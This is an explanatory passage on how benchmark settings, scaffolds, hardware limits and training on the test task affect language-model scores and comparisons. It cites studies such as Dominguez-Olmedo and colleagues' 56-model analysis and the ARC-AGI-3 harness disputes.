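The results depend on how the researchers chose which stage of training to test. Fine-tuning looked best when they chose the stage with the highest score on the challenge set itself, but choosing this way uses labels that the prompted model did not have. The 11-point lead and the 2-point deficit come from choosing by performance on ordinary validation questions, which is fairer. On a third dataset, about duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer, so there was little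 generalization to compare.

The effect of more training data also depends on model size. When Mosbach and colleagues increased the number of examples to 128, the smallest models improved on ordinary questions but stayed poor on HANS, as one would expect from models learning a shortcut. Larger models improved on both. The objection is therefore strongest for small tuned models, which most often produce surprising wins over large prompted models. But 128 examples is far fewer than BERT's 125,000, and the experiment doesn't show what happens with training sets of that size.

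Prompted models may have learned shortcuts too, because most of them were fine-tuned before release. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods for this fine-tuning on data with misleading patterns and found that none was the most robust on every kind of task.

### What matched comparisons show since 2025

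Later experiments with the same model and data have found that the better method depends on what the model has to learn. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash thousands of statements about fictional celebrities. Some descriptions appeared only after the name, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the statements in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right, because it tended to choose names it had seen in the answer position during training. Adding the model's own rephrasings and inferences to the training data largely fixed the problem.

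*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which fine-tuning did better than putting examples in the prompt. The researchers invented artificial languages so that no model could have seen the material before. Each language was a set of rules for producing strings of symbols. The score measured whether a model assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with one error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt instead, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. The two methods did about equally well on languages with altered rules.

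Fine-tuning thus made models that differed widely under prompting look almost identical, probably because a few hundred examples contained everything needed to learn the language. Fine-tuned scores can still separate a well-trained base model from a poor one on a benchmark that also requires knowledge from the original training, such as the science questions that Gröger and colleagues used.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 64 examples. Full fine-tuning taught it the task quickly, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to zero. When given instructions for another task, it began labelling the words of the instructions. LoRA preserved the model's general knowledge with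 64 examples but lost much of it with 512. The researchers deliberately used standard settings and didn't stop training early, so a more careful developer could probably avoid some of the damage. If a table lists fine-tuned scores on several benchmarks under one model's name, the scores may come from separately trained copies, and perhaps no single copy could match them all.

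## What happens to published comparisons when the settings are matched?

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a table comparing them with OpenAI's GPT-4 and other rivals. On MMLU, Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 90.04% to 87.29% when each model wrote 32 chains of thought per question, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when the prompt included five solved examples. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra similarly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 under one set-up and lost to it under another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Matching the settings makes such comparisons fairer, but the choice of setting can still determine which model leads.

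### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, describes the 32-chain method as a vote with a fallback. The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agree, that answer counts. Otherwise the tester ignores all 32 and takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without any reasoning. Google chose the agreement threshold using MMLU's validation questions. An appendix compares this rule with simpler methods.

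| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most probable answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains, plain vote | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains, vote with fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Ultra leads only in the last row. The fallback raised Ultra's score by five points over plain voting but did not improve GPT-4's. Since the fallback can change the result only on questions where the chains disagree, Ultra's direct answers to those questions must have been much more accurate than its votes. If a fifth of the questions fell below the threshold, for example, the direct answers would have had to be 25 percentage points more accurate.

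The last row is a matched comparison, because Google applied the same rule to both models, but it is also the setting that suited Google's model best. Ultra was the first model to beat the 89.8% estimated for human experts, but only under this rule. Someone planning to sample 32 answers and apply the fallback had a good reason to prefer Ultra. Most users in 2023 asked a question once, so the first two rows were more informative for them.

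The report's text also compares scores across rows, setting Ultra's 90.04% against a previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored with five examples. That gives a lead of 3.6 points, larger than the 2.75 points in the matched comparison.

The table mixes test settings even more on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Ultra's 94.4% comes from a vote over 32 samples, GPT-4's 92.0% from fine-tuning plus five examples with reasoning, and Claude 2's 88.0% from a zero-shot test. Where Google ran GPT-4 itself with the same number of examples, Ultra led by only 0.3 points on competition mathematics, 0.5 on a collection of hard reasoning tasks and 1.0 on a new set of programming problems.

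A little extra training could also reverse a ranking. On HellaSwag, with ten examples in the prompt, Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 95.3%. Google then trained Ultra for a hundred more steps on web pages that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set. With one example in the prompt, Ultra then scored 96.0%, ahead of the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4. Google left the higher score out of its main table and took the result as a sign of how much HellaSwag scores depend on a model's training data.

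### GPT-6.2 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2

In ARC-AGI-3, a model sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal of the game. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the number people needed, and 100% means that it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface. It also runs some models with a "provider adapter", which uses memory features built by the model's developer.

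*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's two scores for Astra. The standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 70.3% | 79% |
| Harness adapted to the developer's features | 100% | 97.72% |

The 97.72% score is from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that does not label the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, because it is much higher than Fable's 79% on the standard harness.

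With the standard harness Fable leads by 8.7 points, and with adapters Astra leads by 2.3. Comparing Astra's adapter score with Fable's standard score would give Astra a lead of 21 points, which breaks down as follows:

100 − 79 = (100 − 70.3) + (70.3 − 79) = 29.7 − 8.7

The 29.7-point difference is between two scores for the same model. Only the 8.7-point difference is between Astra and Fable, and it is in Fable's favour.

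### What the adapter changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July test that changed how much of its earlier work a model could use. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action, but the standard harness discarded it after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a record of its past moves and its own brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. In the test, OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as many tokens.

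The adapter mattered even more for the next generation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on games that are not public. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
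| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points on the standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. This is probably because a model that doesn't retain its reasoning after each move needs high effort every time, while one that retains its reasoning can build on it. Since the effect of effort depends on whether the adapter is used, no fixed number of points can convert a standard score into an adapter score.

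The best adapter run scored higher than the best standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. Among the standard runs, the maximum effort setting cost the least, probably because the model wasted fewer moves.

An earlier comparison also used mismatched effort settings. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%, compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored at maximum effort. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was only time to test Opus 5 at high effort. If more effort helps Opus 5 as it helped GPT-6 Astra, its lead would have been larger at maximum effort.

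Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's list of results shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second matches the adapter run. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in two months, but it is 55 points instead of 92. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI based its claim of a new era on the 99.9% score, although ARC Prize had published both GPT-6 scores on the day of the launch.

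In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a custom harness that does far more than preserve a model's memory. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at a lower effort, then reran at maximum effort every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so 95.35% is partly a best-of-two score. That probably doesn't account for most of a gain this large. However, anyone can study the public games while designing a harness, so the result may not carry over to hidden ones.

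### Which settings matter most?

Few benchmarks are as sensitive to the harness as ARC-AGI-3. The research group Epoch AI has collected and measured the effects of several settings on more typical benchmarks, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on the effect of computer hardware.

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Largest difference |
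|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 6 points, not significant |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 11 points |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 points |
| Programming interface | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's models | 3 points |
| Programming interface | tau-bench, MiniMax's model | 23 points |
| Processor and memory limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude | 6 points |
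| Memory limit | SWE-bench, Claude | 1.5 points |

GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It is about as simple as a modern benchmark gets, yet Epoch found that four popular testing programs used four different prompts. Only some of the prompts included an instruction to think step by step. The programs' default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each token, ranged from 0 to 1.

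Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that could easily be chance. The standard error of a single run at 77% is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points, and for the difference between two independent runs it is about 4.2 points. Using the same questions each time reduces the noise somewhat, but Epoch saw differences of this size even when it repeated a test without changing anything. The result does not prove that prompts have no effect. It does suggest that for reasoning models on simple questions, any effect is small compared with what a scaffold can do.

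SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model needs the scaffold's tools to work on them. Epoch judges that the scaffold has the largest influence on agentic scores and that weaker models are especially sensitive to it. This is plausible because a strong model can often work around a poorly designed tool.

The connection to the model can matter as much. Testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. MiniMax itself reported the 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, from comparing its own interface with a generic one. For open-weight models, testers also have to choose a company to run the model. Epoch sent GPQA questions to the same models at different companies and got different scores. Some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests when traffic was heavy.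 In one case, the effort setting never reached gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort, though a table would have listed these as three separate regimes.

In this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, to measure the companies' reliability. It normally makes sure no such errors remain in its results. Newer models had more of these errors than established ones, so the first independent scores for an open model may be too low.

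### When the computer is part of the test

Coding agents run the software they write, which takes memory and processor time. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any task that went over this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

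Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six limits, from the recommended amount to no cap. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the model's score rose by six points.

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely reduced crashes by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four points, as the agent could now use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models started by installing a full set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit.

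A strict resource limit therefore favors economical programs, while a generous one favors models that use plentiful resources well. Both are reasonable things to test. Anthropic recommends stating a guaranteed amount and a hard limit for each task, with the limit low enough that it doesn't change the score beyond ordinary noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount was low enough.

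The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems with up to five times the usual memory and made ten attempts at each. Time of day might also affect scores, because busy servers respond more slowly, though Anthropic had only anecdotal evidence for this.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than three points on an agentic benchmark unless the testers document and match the set-ups. By that rule, Claude Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in R&D World's table, does not show which model is better. The lead is smaller than the effect of hardware alone, and the two models also used different scaffolds.

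### Do developers exaggerate their own scores?

Developers can choose so many of the settings that they could pick the ones that raise their models' scores. Epoch AI checked for this by taking one model from each of eight developers and comparing the GPQA Diamond score the developer reported with the score from its own run.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
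| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For Mistral Large, Epoch used another tester's score that the company had endorsed, and this was lower than Epoch's own.

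The check is good evidence against large exaggerations but not small ones. Epoch divided each difference by its own standard error, and a result is significant at the 5% level only if that ratio exceeds 1.96. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the check could detect only inflation of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. Six of the eight developers' scores are higher than Epoch's, although the average difference is only 0.7 points.

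GPQA is also an easy case, because it needs no tools or scaffold, yet larger disagreements still occur. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus three points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because developers often don't report the prompt and temperature. Agreement on GPQA is weak evidence that scores will agree on agentic coding, where changing the scaffold can move a score by 15 points.

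### One developer's settings over time

Developers also change their test methods between releases, which can make even a single developer's scores hard to compare. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged Opus 4.5's score over five attempts per task. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 attempts. For Opus 4.7, it returned to five attempts and used maximum reasoning effort.

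Of these changes, turning reasoning on is more serious because it can raise the score itself. Averaging over 25 attempts instead of five makes a score more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it, because each attempt still counts separately. In a chart of these releases, any gain from turning reasoning on would look like an improvement in the new model.

The effect of leaving tasks out is easy to bound. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems that Epoch AI describes. If a model solved 70% of those 477 tasks, its score on the full set would be between 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. The missing tasks could change a close ranking but could not explain a ten-point gap.

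OpenAI has made a more important change to how it tests models on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. It reported majority-vote scores over 64 samples for o1 and eight for o3. For GPT-5, it seems to have dropped voting and added tools. Voting, unlike averaging, usually raises the score. Tools let a model run code to calculate, which makes some of the problems much easier. OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing scores with and without tools, but people can easily leave out the footnote when they copy the numbers into another table.

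### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

To compare models fairly, a tester can run them all in the same scaffold or run each in the scaffold that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends a simple shared scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and leading products, such as Claude Code, for finding out what the best systems can do.

The argument for a shared scaffold is that it keeps engineering effort out of the comparison. Developers who tune their own scaffold while watching the benchmark score may end up fitting it to the benchmark. A shared scaffold is also easier for outsiders to inspect and rerun. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also favors a shared scaffold because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the benchmark through a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down and remember.

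OpenAI argues that a generic scaffold can test a model under conditions that nobody uses it in. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning for later steps, and both ChatGPT and its coding product work this way. A scaffold that discards the reasoning tests how well the model performs without information it normally has. This is a strong argument when a score is meant to predict what users will experience.

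One dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features already available for Claude. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied in July that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. But using the same interface for every model isn't necessarily neutral. Even with identical software, a rule that keeps only visible notes will favour models that write good notes. In the November scores, moving from the standard harness to an adapter raised Astra's score by 29.7 points and, if the 97.72% is an adapter score, Fable's by 18.7 points.

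If each model can use its own set-up, testers still have to decide how much help the set-up may give. An adapter that preserves memory seems close to normal use. In another test, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, and the model built a small set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter. Schema goes further by prescribing a method for solving the games.

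Keeping the standard harness also has a practical benefit. With adapters, both leading models score close to 100%, so there is hardly any difference left to measure, whereas the standard scores can still show one. However, the adapter scores are more useful for predicting how either model will do in its own product, and for that purpose the near tie is the better description.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score on its leaderboard, with labels. This is the best available approach because comparing the two scores shows how much a model's performance depends on its set-up. However, testers have to run everything twice, and the labels help only when people copy them along with the numbers.

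### What standard protocols leave unfixed

Researchers have tried to settle such choices in advance by writing a common protocol. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called HELM. Developers had previously tested their models on different benchmarks, and the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests. The Stanford team behind HELM ran 30 models itself and raised that share to 96%. It normally put five solved examples in the prompt, and every model got the same ones.

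OLMES, the standard by Gu and colleagues, is narrower and more exact. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and fixes the wording of the prompt, the five examples and the adjustment for answer length. The tester scores each model with both the cloze and the lettered format and keeps the higher result. This is a compromise between the two approaches to scaffolds, because every model is tested in the same two formats but judged on the one that suits it better.

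Under either protocol, the same prompt can still affect models differently. In Dwivedi and Soni's news-sorting experiment, the same examples helped one model and hurt another, so a ranking still depends on which examples the protocol prescribes.

Strict answer formats have a similar effect. Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks under fixed rules, with no solved examples, a request to reason step by step, the default temperature and no additional system instructions. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes their responses. Epoch counts an answer only if it appears in the required form, so some models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, including Yi-34B-Chat at 15% and an early Mistral model at 13%. Some base models also scored below chance on the image benchmark.

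A protocol can also become outdated as models change. HELM and OLMES date from a time when most tests consisted of a prompt and a short answer. Their original versions don't cover whether a model retains private reasoning between actions or how much memory a coding agent may use. Adding such rules means choosing a scaffold, which will suit some models better than others. After the rules change, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone reruns the old models, which may be impossible if their developers have withdrawn them.

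Even perfectly matched test settings control only what happens after the developer has finished training the model. Google gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps that moved it from behind GPT-4 to ahead of it on HellaSwag, and matching the prompts would not have revealed this extra training.

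## How much measured progress comes from preparation for the test?

Google disclosed Gemini Ultra's extra HellaSwag training, but developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to find such preparation. It can distort measurements of progress as well as comparisons between two models, because if newer models are trained more on benchmark tasks than older ones were, scores will rise even if the models are no better at anything else. In a study of 56 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such training could account for most, and perhaps all, of the lead that newer models had over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

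### What a zero-shot label can hide

"Zero-shot" and "few-shot" describe only the prompt, so a model can earn a zero-shot score after training on thousands of solved examples of the task. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for such examples in the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early instruction-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca was trained on the output of a GPT-3 model and Vicuna on ChatGPT's. They searched for wording typical of each of 16 classification tasks and checked the matches by hand. The table lists every case in which they found examples, with the change in score from the original LLaMA, averaged over zero-shot and few-shot tests.

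| Model | Dataset | Examples found | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | SST-2 | 8 | +14.6% |
| Alpaca | NewsMet | 4 | +7.2% |
| Vicuna | RTE | 33 | +10.6% |
| Vicuna | WNLI | 33 | +7.7% |
| Vicuna | QNLI | 28 | +10.0% |
| Vicuna | FOMC | 1 | −5.4% |

Scores rose in all 5 cases where the search found more than one example, but in only 4 of the 18 where it found none. This fits the idea that even a few examples help, but the evidence is weak. RTE, WNLI and QNLI are all inference tasks, and the same 33 examples were probably counted for both RTE and WNLI. The largest gain, 24.2% for Alpaca on the CREPE dataset, came where the search found no examples. Fine-tuning also taught both models to follow instructions, which could have changed any of these scores.

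Li and Flanigan also compared release dates. They gave the 16 tests to 12 models, making 192 pairs of model and dataset. In 136 pairs, the dataset was older than the model's training data, so the model could have seen it. In those pairs, models were significantly more likely to beat the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common answer. The newer datasets don't seem to have been harder, because fine-tuned models did about equally well on old and new ones. In 51 pairs, the dataset was newer and the model could not reproduce examples of the task when asked. Only one of those results was clearly above the baseline.

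The comparison suggests that a good zero-shot score on an old dataset may depend on earlier exposure to that dataset. It doesn't show that language models can't do unfamiliar tasks. Many of the 51 pairs involve early open models such as GPT-J, and the open models as a group scored close to the baseline even on old datasets. The newest models in the study date from March 2023.

### Leaked questions and practice on the task

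If a model's training data includes the test questions and their answers, the model can recall the answers, and its score will overstate how well it would do on new questions. Practice on the task, by contrast, also helps with new questions, as long as they have the same form. A model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions may do better on MMLU even if none of those questions came from MMLU.

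*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) counts exposure to the same kind of questions as contamination, even if the developers trained on them deliberately, arguing that it undermines a few-shot claim. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a more neutral name, "training on the test task", for any use of knowledge about the test when deciding how to train a model. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

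Preparation for the test can take several forms. The original training data for Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instructions with answers. Stability AI rewrote some of the data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of data for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking how trial versions scored on benchmarks. Developers can also prepare a model for the test unintentionally. In DataComp-LM, a competition to select the best training data from the web, the winning method favoured pages that resembled a popular instruction-tuning dataset. Some data that seems to be of higher quality may simply contain more practice for the test.

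Keeping test questions secret prevents leaks but not practice on similar questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found in controlled experiments that long solutions are exponentially harder to memorize than short ones. Leaks should therefore matter most on benchmarks with short answers, while practice can also help with long mathematical solutions.

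### Fifty-six models before and after the same training

The study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, measured the effect of practice without knowing what was in each model's training data. The researchers tested base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, always with five examples in the prompt. They estimated each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, with a standard approximation:

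training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was similar, at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

They then divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data in late 2023. To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this formula to the scores:

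A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
| C | Training compute in FLOP |
| c_e | Logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance |
| α | Accuracy gained per unit of log C beyond that point |
| N | 1 for a model trained after November 2023, 0 for an older one |
| θ | Average lead of newer models at equal compute |
| r | Accuracy from guessing: 0.25 on MMLU, about 0 on GSM8K |

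The term with max is zero until log C reaches c_e, so the formula predicts chance-level scores for small models and then scores that rise linearly with log C. If two models have the same compute and only one is new, only the θN term differs, so the predicted difference in their scores is θ. The formula assumes that this lead is the same at every scale, which can't be exactly right, because a new model too small to do better than guessing would still get the bonus. The formula still explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

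Newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, the two groups scored within about half a point of each other on both benchmarks, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

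The newer models' leads vanished because the older models gained much more from the training, with some rising more than ten points from chance level. One would expect this if the newer models had already had most of the practice.

### Two ways to recreate the gap

The researchers tested this explanation by trying to reproduce the gap in two experiments. In the first, they used only older models. They gave a copy of each larger model some task training, then compared the trained copies with the untrained models. In the second, they changed only the form of the questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard used cloze scoring for ARC and HellaSwag, so models never saw the list of options. The researchers rewrote both benchmarks as lettered multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU.

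The table shows the size of each gap in percentage points, ignoring its direction. None of the gaps smaller than two points is statistically significant.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap | After the same training for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
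| Newer and older models, cloze | ARC | 0.1 | |
| Newer and older models, letters | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, cloze | HellaSwag | 1.2 | |
| Newer and older models, letters | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Practice alone gave older models a slightly larger lead than newer models had. This shows that practice could explain the original gap, and that equal training removes an advantage known to come from practice. It doesn't show that practice caused the newer models' lead, since better data or methods might have had a similar effect.

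The second experiment is more informative because the questions and answers stay the same. If newer models had memorized the answers to ARC or knew more science, they should have led with cloze scoring too, but they led only when the answer was a letter. Their lead on MMLU also shrank, to 0.8 points, when the researchers switched that test to cloze scoring. So the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have been mostly skill at multiple choice, with little or no extra knowledge.

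Independent evidence supports the idea that a test's format can hide what a model knows. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that more demanding test formats lower scores most for models that are small or have had little training. Two models with similar knowledge could therefore get different scores because only one can handle the format, though the study did not compare models by release date.

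GSM8K has no equivalent of the cloze test. Its answers are worked solutions, which makes it harder to tell gains from practice apart from mathematical ability. So the evidence that newer models led on GSM8K only because of preparation is weaker.

### Rankings, progress and sudden gains

The same training also changed the order of the models. Among the 56 models, the average move was 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and the largest moves were 16 and 21 places. Some of this movement is probably noise, because when many models have similar scores, a small change in score can move a model several places. Later studies have tested whether equal training also makes rankings agree from one benchmark to another.

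The extra training also changed how whole model families compared. Before it, every Pythia model scored at chance level, whatever its size, and Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2. Pythia's original training data probably contained little practice for the test, while Qwen 1.5's deliberately included instructions. After the same extra training, scores in all three families depended mainly on compute and followed nearly the same line.

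To measure progress over time, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve through the best score at each level of compute, first using only the older models and then using all of them. The area between the curves shows how much the newer models improved on the older ones. Giving all the models the same training before the test reduced that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU, a factor of six, and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, a factor of about five. The area measures progress at a given level of compute, so it doesn't include progress that comes from using more compute.

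Practice also changed how much compute models needed to do better than guessing. On MMLU, the older models stayed near 25% until they reached a certain amount of compute and then improved quickly, a pattern that researchers call emergence. The table shows the effect of giving these models more multiple-choice training. R² measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between the score and the logarithm of compute, with 1 being a perfect fit.

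| Training examples | Compute at which scores leave chance | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, models began to score above chance at about one twenty-third of the compute originally needed. That is roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 410 million parameters. The smaller models evidently had useful knowledge that the test could not detect.

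The jump on MMLU remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities a model assigns. This is evidence against an earlier explanation for emergence, that accuracy can hide gradual improvement because it counts each answer as right or wrong. Cloze scoring produced a smoother rise, which again suggests that the lettered format contributes to the jump. Training on the task makes the jump appear in smaller models, so researchers can also use such training to predict sudden gains in larger ones.

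### How firm is the result?

A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report a second analysis that allows a more flexible relationship between compute and scores. After equal training, it puts the newer models' lead at −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and at 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The 95% intervals are:

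MMLU: −2.2 to 1.4 points

GSM8K: −6.3 to 6.3 points

At most about a fifth of the original 7.3-point lead on MMLU could have survived, and up to a third of the 19-point lead on GSM8K. The data therefore support the claim that most of the lead came from preparation, but they can't show that all of it did.

The extra training may also have made the groups equal by holding back the newer models. The standard training settings lowered the scores of seven newer models, including Llama 3 8B and all three Qwen 2 models, so the researchers trained those models more gently. They also tried five learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the weights, and gave every newer model the one that produced its best MMLU score. Older models kept their original settings. The difference between the groups moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points and was still not significant. This check is convincing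 for MMLU, but the researchers did not repeat it on GSM8K.

Moving the cutoff from November 2023 to September 2023 or January 2024 also made little difference. Dividing the models by language instead of date gave similar results. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and both leads disappeared after equal training. The finding also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, though their initial gap was smaller, probably because most had already been trained on similar tasks.

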